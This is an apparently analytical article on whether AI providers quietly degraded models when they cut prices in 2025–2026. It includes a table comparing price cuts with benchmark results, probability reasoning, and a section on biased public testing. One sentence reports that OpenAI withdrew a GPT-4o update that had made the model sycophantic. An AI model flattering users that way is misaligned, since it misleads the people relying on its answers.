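DeepSeek invited customers to compare the two models and report any problems, according to the email that lionkor (2026) posted in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. Customers had four days, which was enough time to run a panel on both models and save the answers, but not to fix any problems they found.

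The redirection of the older V4-Flash did go ahead, but it is a poor example of a price cut because V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, more than the $0.28 V4-Flash cost when it launched in April.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Price cut | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, same model | 80% | ARC Prize's tests before and after | No difference found |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, same model | 75% | – | Open |
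| GPT-5.6 Luna, same model | 80% | Possible baseline from 17 July | Open |
| Fable 5.1, new version | 75% on cached input | Coding Agent Index | About 3 points higher |
| GPT-6 Sol, new version | 50% | Intelligence Index and Coding Agent Index | 1 point higher overall, probably about 3 lower in coding |
| GPT-6 Luna, new version | 50% on input, 58% on output | Coding Agent Index | 2 points lower |
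| Opus 5.5, new version | 20%, and 60% on cached input | Rank on the Intelligence Index, LiveNerf's control | Probably higher |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, new version | 50% on cached input | Intelligence Index | 4 points higher |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, new version | 20%, and 60% on cached input | Intelligence Index | 5 points higher |
| V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, redirection | 70% on output at peak hours | DeepSeek's own claim | Cancelled |

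Four of the six cheaper new versions scored, or probably scored, higher than their predecessors. GPT-6 Luna scored lower on the coding index, and GPT-6 Sol had a mixed result. Neither case shows a provider secretly making a model worse, because customers could stay on GPT-5.6 at the old price.

Woolf concludes that the models whose prices fell in 2026 don't appear to have "cut any corners" on quality. He calls GPT-6 Sol a dud earlier in the same article, so he presumably means the October line-up, which included GPT-6.1 Sol. The scores for the new versions mostly support his conclusion. He had also used GPT-6.1 Sol and found it comparable to Astra.

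For models that kept their name, he has much less evidence for his conclusion. The o3 retest is encouraging, but one test that found no loss hardly limits how common losses might be. Even if nine in ten of these price cuts made the model worse, a tester who checked one at random would have a one in ten chance of finding nothing wrong, and a higher chance if the test missed small losses.

### Losses without a price cut

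The best-documented losses in quality during these two years had causes other than price cuts. Anthropic has described three serving bugs from 2025 and three harmful changes to Claude Code in 2026. OpenAI found that older machines had made Codex slightly worse, and it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. Neither company's account connects any of these eight problems with a price cut.

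Most losses would fall outside the weeks after a price cut even if they happened at random times, so their timing doesn't show that cuts are harmless. Suppose a provider cuts prices six times a year and a customer counts any loss in the following two weeks as coming after a cut. Those periods cover 12 of the year's 52 weeks. The chance that eight losses at random times would all fall outside those periods is (40/52)⁸, or about 12 percent. That isn't rare enough to show that cuts are safer than ordinary weeks, and some of the eight losses weren't independent anyway.

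At least three of the eight came from attempts to save computing or tokens: the approximate method for picking likely tokens, the lower default effort and the removal of old reasoning. Savings like these can hurt quality even when the price isn't cut at the same time.

People also complain when there has been no price cut and no clear loss of quality. Stet reran GPT-5.5 on 21 programming tasks after complaints of this kind. *A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims* reports that the agent took 611 seconds per task in the second run, up from 558, and read 21 percent more input tokens. A slower model could seem worse to users even if its code is just as good. With only 21 tasks, the extra time may also be due to chance.

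### Which tests reach the public

Independent testing firms compete to score a new model on its first day because a launch is news, but they have little reason to rerun their tests when an old model's price drops. Public test results are therefore scarcest for models that kept their name, which customers can't compare before and after the cut themselves, as they usually can with a new version and the one it replaced.

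The known faults are also a skewed sample. Anthropic and OpenAI investigated after many people had complained, so the problems they published are mostly ones that users could notice. A two-point loss spread evenly across all customers' requests would probably lead to few complaints and no postmortem.

A company that reruns a fixed set of questions after a price cut and finds no change has little reason to publish the result, and one that finds a loss may switch to another model without reporting it. ARC Prize's retest of o3 became public partly because so many people suspected that the model had got worse. Someone presumably has Luna's mid-July answers to a fixed set of questions in a product log, but has never thought to rerun the questions.
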